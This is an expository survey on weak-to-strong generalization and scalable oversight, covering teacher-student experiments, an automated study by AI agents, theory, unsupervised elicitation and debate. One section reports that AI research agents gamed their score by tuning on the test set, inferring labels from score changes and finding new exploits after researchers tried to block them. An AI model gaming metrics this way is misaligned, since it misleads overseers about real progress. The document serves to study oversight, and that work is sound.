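A learner that trains on flawed labels can correct the flaws or reproduce them. Yudkowsky and other sceptics expect it to reproduce any mistakes that follow a rule, because learning the rule helps it predict the teacher's labels. Optimists expect a learner with broad earlier training to recognize the concept the teacher meant and apply that instead. Researchers can test these predictions in weak-to-strong experiments, where a small AI model teaches a larger one to answer questions whose answers the researchers already know.

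### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues introduced these experiments at OpenAI in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest, and none had been given the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions from 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. In the chess task, a model had to find the best move in a puzzle. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which of two responses a person had preferred, using data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

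Almost every student outperformed its teacher, though by very different amounts. The table gives the PGR, where 0 means the student only matched its teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

| Task | PGR from ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Training the student to trust its own answers |
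| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 0.4 in some cases when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of teachers of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, hardly ever over 0.2 | Extra practice at predicting the text of the responses |

In the chain of teachers, the smallest model teaches a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next. This method suits chess, where students did best with teachers close to their own size. It barely helped on the language tasks and did not help with reward modelling.

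The reward-modelling result is the most discouraging, because developers rely on reward models to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for models that exceed human abilities unless researchers improve it. The correct labels in this task also only record which response a person preferred, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would have learned people's biases.

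A student can beat its teacher without gaining anything from the teacher's labels. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model could solve with no teaching.

### How much the students copied

A student that always gave the right answer would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. After ordinary training, students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, so they had learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop raised it by only about 0.05.

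Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy those mistakes and the training rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has trouble reproducing a smaller model's errors from limited data. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns errors that the learner can describe briefly, because a small language model's mistakes may have no brief description in the larger model's concepts.

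The students also seemed to learn more than they showed in their answers. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the student's internal activity. The classifier was 72% accurate before the student had learned from its teacher and 78% accurate afterwards, compared with 82% for a student that had learned from correct labels throughout. The teacher's flawed labels had made the right concept easier to find inside the student. Finding it still required correct labels, which Jiao and colleagues also used when they retrained the final layer of their chess model.

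The most successful method on the language tasks encourages students to act on what they already know. It trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. The student's answer rounds up to 100%. If that answer has three quarters of the weight, the target is

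¼ · 30% + ¾ · 100% = 82.5%

so the student keeps its view, whereas ordinary training would have pulled it towards 30%. The weight of the student's answer starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the teacher has the most influence at the beginning.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method assumes that a student that confidently disagrees with its teacher is usually right. This assumption is reasonable when the student is much stronger and the questions are familiar, but the method would reinforce any error the student is confident about.

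### When errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also built artificial teachers to test which kinds of mistakes students copy. In one experiment, teacher and student were simple classifiers that answered science questions by reading a language model's internal activity. The teacher had only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's labels, and it hardly improved on them. The researchers then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to keep the overall accuracy the same. The student became much more accurate than these labels. When they instead added random flips to the limited teacher's labels, the student recovered to about that teacher's accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

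Another experiment kept the number of wrong labels the same but changed which language questions had them, and the student's performance varied greatly. The student learned the mistakes quickly when they were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when they were spread at random. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. A developer choosing between two equally accurate teachers should prefer the one whose mistakes the student is less likely to copy.

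In an extreme version of the experiment, the researchers added a sentence to each question giving the teacher's opinion of the answer, so the student could match every label by repeating that opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002. With the confidence method, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the method still helped on several tasks. This is strong evidence for the sceptics' view that if a learner can easily tell what its teacher would say, ordinary training will teach it to say the same.

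Human teachers may be easy to copy in this way. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they will have learned from human writing. The students in the main experiments had no such training in predicting smaller models, so the results may be too optimistic about human teachers.

The researchers also point out that their students had probably seen people perform many of these tasks, or similar ones, in their pretraining data. A model that exceeds human abilities will have no such examples of the performance its developers want. To test whether students need these examples, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to teach a classifier built on DINO, a model that had learned only from unlabelled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, and its best student reached 64.2%. The same student reached 74.9% when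 trained on correct labels, so the PGR was about 0.42. This shows that a student can improve on its teacher without having seen anyone else do the task.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with publicly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to teach Llama 3 8B (eight billion). The student outperformed its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models.

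Increasing the effect was harder. The confidence method beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence for a typical benefit was weak, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 on two statistical tests. The earlier study also found little benefit for models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but this brought no consistent improvement. Discarding the labels that a simpler classifier most strongly disagreed with made the results worse. The group suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

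The group also explains the effect in terms of evidence and prior belief. The labels fit the teacher's habits better than they fit the truth, so a student will reach the truth only if its prior belief favours the truth strongly enough to outweigh the labels. Strengthening the student's initial tendencies is also risky, because after many rounds of relabelling its own data, a student might settle on whatever answers it produces most readily, whether or not they relate to the task.

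### Nine AI agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave the problem to nine AI agents, each a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find ways for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to teach Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, on test data drawn partly from sources absent from the training data.

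Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a combined 800 hours of work at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still achieved almost three times the researchers' score.

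One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, learns an error model of the teacher from data. Its name, EM, stands for expectation–maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden facts, here the correct labels, and fitting a model that depends on them. It works as follows:

1. Before training the student, ask it each question in several wordings, and with the two responses in both orders. Record which response it favours, how strongly, and how consistently.
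2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong in different circumstances, such as when it is unsure or when the student disagrees with it. Choose the estimates that make the teacher's labels most probable.
3. Combine each of the teacher's labels with the student's own leaning to get a probability that each response is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to improve the estimates of the teacher's errors, and repeat.

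For example, suppose the student's leaning gives odds of 3 to 1 that response A is better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time in such cases, its label is 1.5 times as likely if B is better than if A is. The combined odds are then 3 to 1.5, or 2 to 1, in favour of A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, its label is nine times as likely if B is better, and the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of B.

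The method doesn't require anyone to describe the teacher's mistakes by hand, which Christiano considered very difficult. But it relies on the student's initial tendencies to identify mistaken labels. If teacher and student both favour longer responses, the method cannot detect that this is a bias.

The agents' other methods also used substitutes for correct labels. One, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for confident answers that didn't change when the two responses swapped places. This removes errors that depend on the order of the responses, but a student that always prefers the longer response would also pass the test. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, trained the student only on the half of the examples that scored best on several measures, including whether the teacher had given similar examples the same label. This resembles the theory by Lang and colleagues, in which correctly labelled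 neighbours help a student override a mistake.

### How far the agents' results carry over

Some of the agents also raised their scores without improving the teaching, because the PGR only partly specified what the researchers wanted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could train many versions of a model and keep whichever happened to score best. Others ignored the teacher and exploited patterns in the data, checked answers by other means, or worked out correct labels from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

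Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that bypassed the task. Even so, the 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents tune on the test set.

Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct, changing only the settings. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human benchmark. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure on code to the method's heavy reliance on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker for code than for mathematics.

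The researchers also tried the EM method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with data on which chat responses people found helpful. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only asked it to choose between A and B, without letting it reason first. In their report, they identify the method in this test as EM, which had scored well below 0.97, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method.

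The study shows that ordinary training can leave much of a student's ability unused, at least on these tasks. It has not produced a method that works reliably for other models and tasks.

### When correction is possible

Theoretical work from 2026 helps explain why students correct their teachers' errors in some experiments and copy them in others. Most of it studies learners much simpler than language models, so that researchers can calculate the learners' errors.

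*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what the student must learn beforehand. In the paper's mathematical model, the student has to find one direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts from a random direction makes no progress, even with correct labels, so it cannot beat a teacher that already has an approximate answer. If pretraining has brought the student close enough to the right direction, the teacher's labels can move it closer, until the teacher's bias prevents further improvement.

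A test for the same pattern in real language models used 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining. Each snapshot learned from the labels of a smaller model in the same family to predict which responses people would judge more helpful or less harmful. The earliest snapshots, including about the first 15 from Pythia, did not outperform their teachers. Later ones did, and their performance eventually levelled off. Students did better when a simple classifier could more easily read the relevant concept from their internal activity before they received any labels. This supports the argument that weak labels can point to a concept the student already has. The evidence is not conclusive, because pretraining improves many abilities at once, but how easily the classifier could read the concept predicted success better than the models' general skill at predicting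 text.

Even a student with the right concept will fall short if its teacher cannot see something that matters. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the teacher's random errors from its blind spots, which are aspects of the task it cannot represent. Suppose house prices depend on floor area and, independently, on garden size, but the teacher's data include only floor area. A student that can see both, and learns from the teacher's estimates, will conclude that gardens add nothing to the price. If gardens account for 20% of the variation in prices, the student will never explain that 20%, however many estimates it receives, though it could have learned the value of a garden from real prices.

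Random errors are easier to remove. The student first learns the patterns that account for most of the variation in its data. If the real task depends on a few such patterns, training can stop before the student learns much of the noise in the teacher's labels. Wu and colleagues prove that a student with enough labels will then beat its teacher, and that with the right stopping point the PGR approaches 1 as the teacher's own training data increase. But these results assume that the teacher has no blind spots, so they apply to a teacher who knows what matters but estimates it imprecisely, not to one who misses a consideration altogether.

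Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how large the improvement can be. Their teacher is a small network in which only the final layer learns, while the features it works with are random and fixed. The student is a network of the same kind with unlimited width. In this setting,

student error ≥ (teacher error)²

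where the error is the average squared mistake, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's error can fall to 0.01 at best. If the teacher's error is 0.5, the student's cannot fall below 0.25, so a poor teacher leaves the student with much less room to improve.

The square arises because only part of the teacher's error is random. In the simplest case, a teacher with an error of 0.1 captures 90% of the right answer on average. The missing 10%, which is the same for every teacher of that size, contributes 0.1², or 0.01, to the error. The remaining 0.09 comes from the particular random features this teacher received. A student can filter out much of the 0.09, but it can't recover the missing 10% from the labels.

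To come close to the limit, the student has to stop training at the right time, because it misses part of the answer if it stops too early and reproduces the teacher exactly if it never stops. Oliveira and Paquette also show that when a task combines simple and complex patterns, the best stopping times for different patterns can conflict, and the student then falls short of the limit. Their results for specific networks rely on an approximation that closely matches their simulations but that they have not fully proved.

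A student can outperform even a teacher with the same capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study two linear models with the same features and training rule, and no early stopping. If each has 1,000 adjustable weights, a student trained on at least 1,000 of the teacher's labels becomes an exact copy. With 600 labels, many sets of weights would fit, and training produces the smallest. That set preserves more of what the teacher learned about the features that vary most in the data than about the others. If those high-variance features contain more of the truth and less of the teacher's error, the student improves on its teacher.

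With too few labels, the student loses too much of what the teacher got right. The useful range of label counts depends on how noisy the teacher's data were and how unevenly the features vary. If all the features vary equally, the student loses what the teacher got right and what it got wrong in the same proportion, so it never improves on the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

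More labels can do harm here because the teacher's mistakes are fixed once its training ends, so further labels only help the student learn them more precisely. In these models, the student avoids copying its teacher only if something, such as limited training or limited data, stops it from fitting the labels perfectly. Developers would have to choose that limit without knowing the correct answers, and OpenAI's language experiments showed that the teacher's labels are a poor guide to when to stop training.

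## Whether improvement extends to cases the teacher cannot check

Most of these experiments tested students on the same kinds of question their teachers had labelled. But a learner that exceeds its teacher is most useful on cases the teacher has never judged or could not judge. A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes on familiar questions may still fail on unfamiliar ones, and it is unclear how anyone would detect those failures if the teacher cannot check the student's answers.

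### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models that learn from a weak teacher still work on preferences from another source. They used six public datasets, three about which of two responses is more helpful and three about which is less harmful. Even datasets in the same category differ in their prompts, the style and length of their responses, and who judged them. For example, the preferences in HelpSteer3 come from human annotators, while those in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings.

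For each dataset, a small teacher model learned from the original labels on half of the training data, then labelled the other half to train a larger student model. Le and colleagues tested both models on new examples from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the category, which neither model had seen. They measured how far the student beat its teacher on each dataset. If the student fell below its teacher on the original dataset, they subtracted that loss from its gain elsewhere. For example, a student that beat its teacher by 5 points on a new dataset but fell 3 points below it on the original one would have a net gain of 2.

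They also report the PGR, which is misleading when the teacher is already almost as good as the ceiling. In one case the teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling was 88.05% and the student scored 89.20%, so the PGR was

(89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4

or 1537.5%, for a gain of little more than one point. The gap of 0.08 points was also much smaller than the variation between training runs, so another run could have made the ratio negative. On a different harmlessness dataset, the same student scored 0.39 points below its teacher.

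Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset draws the student towards features peculiar to that dataset and away from the broader knowledge it gained in pretraining. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before this training and penalizes the student for drifting away from it:

loss = mismatch with the teacher's labels + λ · drift

Drift is the average squared difference between the student's internal activity and the copy's when both process the same responses. λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The smallest of the three values tested worked best, because a stronger penalty kept the student from learning the task.

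The table shows accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, a dataset of human preferences, for students trained on other data. The last column is for a model of the student's size trained on the original labels of the training dataset.

| Models and training dataset | Weak teacher | Ordinary student | Anchored student | Trained on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 62.14% | 62.74% | 66.55% | 64.67% |
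| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 52.96% | 54.42% | 61.15% | 60.98% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 59.43% | 59.39% | 56.82% | 58.40% |

With the Llama models and UltraFeedback, anchoring raised the student's gain over its teacher from 0.60 to 4.41 points. With the Qwen models and HelpSteer3, the anchored student scored 2.61 points below its teacher. The model that learned from the original labels also fell below the teacher, so better labels would not have prevented this. Across all the datasets and models, anchoring was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods.

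Most of the students' shortfall on new datasets came from the change of dataset rather than from the teacher's mistakes. On a new dataset, ordinary students scored on average 6.37 points below a model trained on that dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues calculate that 5.22 points of this gap would have remained if the students had learned from the original labels instead of a weak teacher's. The weak labels accounted for the other 1.15 points, which anchoring reduced to 0.23.

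Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in what annotators want rather than a failure to generalize. A reward model that had learned one group's preferences perfectly would still not match another group's. The study also does not test cases that nobody can judge, since a person or GPT-4 had judged every test pair.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness. When the test data differed from the training data, ordinary weak-to-strong training often produced a student that did worse than its teachers. The paper's method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. It outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data, in tasks that included classifying images and predicting preferences, and it gave more weight to the more accurate teachers.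 The weighting helps only when some teachers handle the new cases better than others.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers have also trained models on problems that are easy to label and tested them on harder ones. An early study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), compared models trained on easy questions, on hard questions, or on neither. It reports that easy training data brought 70–100% of the improvement on hard questions that hard training data did. If hard data raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 70%, easy data would raise it to between 64% and 70%. Easy data could be the better choice when the labels on hard questions were less reliable or more expensive. The benefit seemed to decline when the gap in difficulty was large enough.

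*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to evaluators by training one on mathematics problems from the three easiest of five levels, then using it to guide another model's learning on harder problems. This sometimes worked better than training a model on solutions or final answers from all five levels. The result supports the argument that judging is easier than producing, because the ability to judge carried over to problems harder than any with human labels.

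Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped most with groups of similar difficulty. When the difference in difficulty was large, the models sometimes did worse than with no training.

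The studies may conflict partly because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as the school grade a question is meant for, had little relation to how hard questions are for models. The questions that people can easily label therefore include many that are hard for a model. A teacher limited to those questions would still expose the learner to a wide range of difficulty, which is more favourable than training on only one of the ten groups.

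Adding harder problems to training can even reduce performance, perhaps because problems that are too hard for a learner add more noise than information. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) describes a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model solved 29.0% of fourth-level problems when it trained only on the three easiest levels, but 12.5% when it trained on all five.

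Learners can have more trouble when a problem changes form than when it gets harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that practice on simpler problems usually helped models with more complex ones of the same form, such as plans with more steps. But the benefit was almost zero, or negative, when the same procedures appeared in a different representation. Success on longer versions of familiar problems is therefore weak evidence that a learner will handle unfamiliar kinds of problem.

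Jin and colleagues proposed a critique method in June 2026 in which a strong model revises its answer after a weak model comments on it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model solved 40% by itself. Its comments helped raise the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On an instruction-following test with different models, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

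Some of this gain may come from the chance to revise, because the comparison did not include a strong model revising its answers without comments. In one test, the researchers deliberately reused comments that had turned correct answers into wrong ones. Even so, at least one of 16 revised answers was right for 88.0% of the instructions, compared with 77.8% for 16 unrevised answers.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after receiving useful comments. They kept a comment only if it led to a correct answer, so the method still needs correct answers during training. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% before falling to 39.3% by the end of training.

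### Telling insight from error

All these measurements, like the scores that guided the agents in Anthropic's automated study, rely on correct labels that a real overseer would lack.

Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and a student disagrees with the teacher on 20% of them. The student's accuracy is 90% if it is right every time they disagree, and 50% if it is wrong every time. The teacher sees the same amount of disagreement in both cases. Rechecking the disputed questions helps only if the teacher can now judge them better.

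A method for selecting good labels faces the same difficulty. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a system that uses a weak teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students matched and sometimes exceeded models trained on correct labels. The predictor also worked on somewhat different data from the same subjects. But training the predictor requires labels already known to be correct or incorrect, and nobody can confirm that it still works where no such labels exist.

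*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents that do safety research. It contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The danger lies in fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. AI systems' skill at writing is weak evidence that they will do well on those tasks, because people can judge writing well enough to train systems on it directly.

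Training on approval can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a reviewer notices nine kinds of error out of ten, and the learner stops making those nine. The remaining errors are all of the tenth kind, so the reviewer will find nothing wrong with the learner's work.

Developers might instead train a system on an easier task and hope that its skill carries over. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, a system could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning how to detect dishonesty. To find out how well the skill carried over, someone would have to judge the system's work on the real task or have a theory of generalization good enough to predict the result. Nobody has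 such a theory yet.

Researchers can at least test such methods on substitutes for the real problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert teacher cannot, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. These tests would measure how often a method works when the teacher cannot check the answers. Applying the results to questions that no expert can answer would still require assuming that those questions are similar to the ones tested.

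### Consistency as evidence

An overseer without correct labels could look for answers that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that labels a whole dataset this way, with no labels from people. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

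Mutual predictability measures how confidently a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and α (alpha) sets how much this measure counts in the score. The second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling answer A as better than B and also B as better than A. Without it, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The search begins with a few random labels, often eight, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

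On two tasks, models trained on the resulting labels were almost as accurate as models trained on correct labels. They scored 77.0% compared with 78.1% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions. Models far exceed people at judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. On that task, the method was about 80% accurate, while human annotators were 60% accurate.

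Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant with a reward model based on such labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they do not show that the assistant surpassed that model's standards.

The method fails when the teacher has an unusual preference. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to judge which of two poems was better by that standard. It did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with a good poem. Consistency can only bring out concepts that the model already associates with the task, so it cannot reveal an unusual preference that nobody has communicated.

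*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why consistency can help. Choosing the most coherent answers amounts to choosing the ones that a pretrained model can describe most briefly. This is a form of Occam's razor in which pretraining determines what counts as simple. It works well when the truth is simple in that sense, but a popular error or a political attitude may be just as simple.

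In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for this weakness. In one dataset, political statements varied in both truth and leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning even when prompted to identify the true ones. In another test, the methods had to recognize malicious computer commands after training on examples that were almost all harmless. A third dataset mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. Ideally, a method would be confident about the solutions and uncertain about the value judgements.

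No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. One method learned from easy labelled examples, which were statements about which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining these labels with unsupervised methods, and combining the predictions of several unsupervised methods, but neither approach fully solved the problem. The researchers could see the failures because they had the correct labels, but an overseer without them would have seen only a consistent set of answers.

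### Later outcomes and formal checks

Some judgements can be checked by waiting. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how science can correct errors that most experts share, but they note that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

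Waiting to see the outcome does not help if the mistake does irreversible harm. Someone who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may discover the error only after deploying it. Outcomes may also leave the important question unanswered. After building a road, a city can measure how much time drivers save, but that does not show whether the time saved was worth the loss of a neighbourhood.

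In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can immediately test every step of a proof against fixed rules. A learner can try to prove a theorem that none of its teachers could prove, and the checker will reject any invalid proof. The learner can therefore surpass people without anyone judging the individual steps. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but this is usually much easier than finding or checking the proof.

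Computer programs are harder to check because the requirements may be incomplete. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Tests can also miss errors, since a program can pass all of them and fail on other inputs.

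### Strengthening the teacher

Developers could use AI to improve the teacher's judgement instead of replacing it. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones and gives these to AI assistants. A new model learns to produce the answers that the whole team would give, and copies of this model become the assistants for harder questions. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Proponents hope that each debater will expose any false step in its opponent's argument, so the judge needs to settle only the disputed step.

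In theory, debate allows a judge to decide questions far beyond their own ability, because checking an answer is easier than finding one, and debate extends this advantage over several rounds of claims and objections. If both debaters play perfectly and the judge applies the right standard, the debater with the correct answer can always win.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough for questions that depend on judgement. Dividing a question such as "Is this AI system safe?" produces smaller ones, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about those too. Dividing the question still helps if people can judge the smaller ones more accurately than the original, but it is not yet known how often they can.

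The answers also have to be combined. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and its being false would make all ten wrong, that chance is at least 5%. Someone who checks each study separately could miss the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate and amplification have no good way to account for such connections.

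Most theory about debate also assumes that the debaters already know how to play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study how debaters could learn to do so. In their model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each one, the first debater proposes and defends an answer, the second responds, and the judge gives a verdict. The correct answer is the one the first debater could defend against every possible reply. The debaters do not know in advance which arguments this judge will accept, and they see only the verdicts, never the correct answers.

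Trying to win can be a poor way to learn in this setting. A second debater that considers only its worst possible losses has no reason to prefer one strategy to another, because a perfect opponent would beat it every time. It may therefore choose replies that leave a wrong answer unchallenged. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the same question comes up repeatedly. With a one-in-four chance, the first debater starts with a wrong answer that the second never exposes, and the first debater repeats that answer indefinitely. If the second debater instead minimizes only the losses it could have avoided, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

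Even this better goal does not always work. In another example, opposed debaters can get half of the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments in order to learn about the judge's standards from the verdict, even if those arguments would not help either side win.

Human judges also make mistakes, and in this model a few wrong verdicts can lead to many mistakes by the learner. Let d be the most mistakes that the best cooperating debaters would make with a judge who never errs. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k · d. They also show that cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16 · k · d. When a learner sees the labels directly, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. If d is large, a judge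 who errs in 1% of debates could therefore leave the learner wrong much more than 1% of the time.

These results show that a judge who is nearly always right may not be a good enough teacher, and that a good method for checking answers is not necessarily good for training. They concern idealized debaters and examples built to be difficult, so they do not establish how often debate would fail with language models.

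### Mathematics and values

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 survey, classify learning methods by what people still have to provide:

| Level | Where the feedback and tasks come from |
|---|---|
| L0 | People judge each attempt |
| L1 | A reusable evaluator applies criteria that people supplied |
| L2 | Rewards come from sources other than human evaluation, such as test results or agreement among the model's own answers |
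| L3 | The system also generates its own tasks or environments |
| L4 | The system's abilities, rewards, tasks and environments develop together |

The levels describe who does the work, and a higher level does not mean a system is more reliable. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. A system that invented its own theorems and sent its proofs to a proof checker would need very little from people, but its feedback would be as reliable as the checker. A system that invented moral questions and rewarded itself for consistent answers would need equally little from people, but nothing outside it would correct a consistent mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the accuracy of the feedback separately from the system's ability.

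A proof checker can play this role because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a valid proof. Anyone who accepts the rules has good reason to accept a proof that passes, however surprising the result. People have no comparable agreement on how to check a value judgement, and if Armstrong is right that values have no ground truth, better observation will not reveal a ground truth to check against. An overseer could consult people's approval, their later regret or their views after a debate, but these are also human judgements and may be mistaken.

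Many practical questions combine facts and values. Later outcomes can test a prediction about whether a pension reform would leave retired people poorer, but they cannot test a judgement about how to weigh retired people's interests against those of younger workers. A record of accurate predictions would be a reason to trust a learner on the first question, but it would not show that the learner had the right answer to the second.

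Suppose a learner trained on people's moral judgements condemns a practice that almost everyone accepts. It may have applied the principle behind their best judgements more consistently than they do, or it may have learned a pattern that they would reject. People could ask for its reasons and might come to agree. But if training rewarded it for being convincing, it could give persuasive reasons in either case, so their agreement would not show which had happened.
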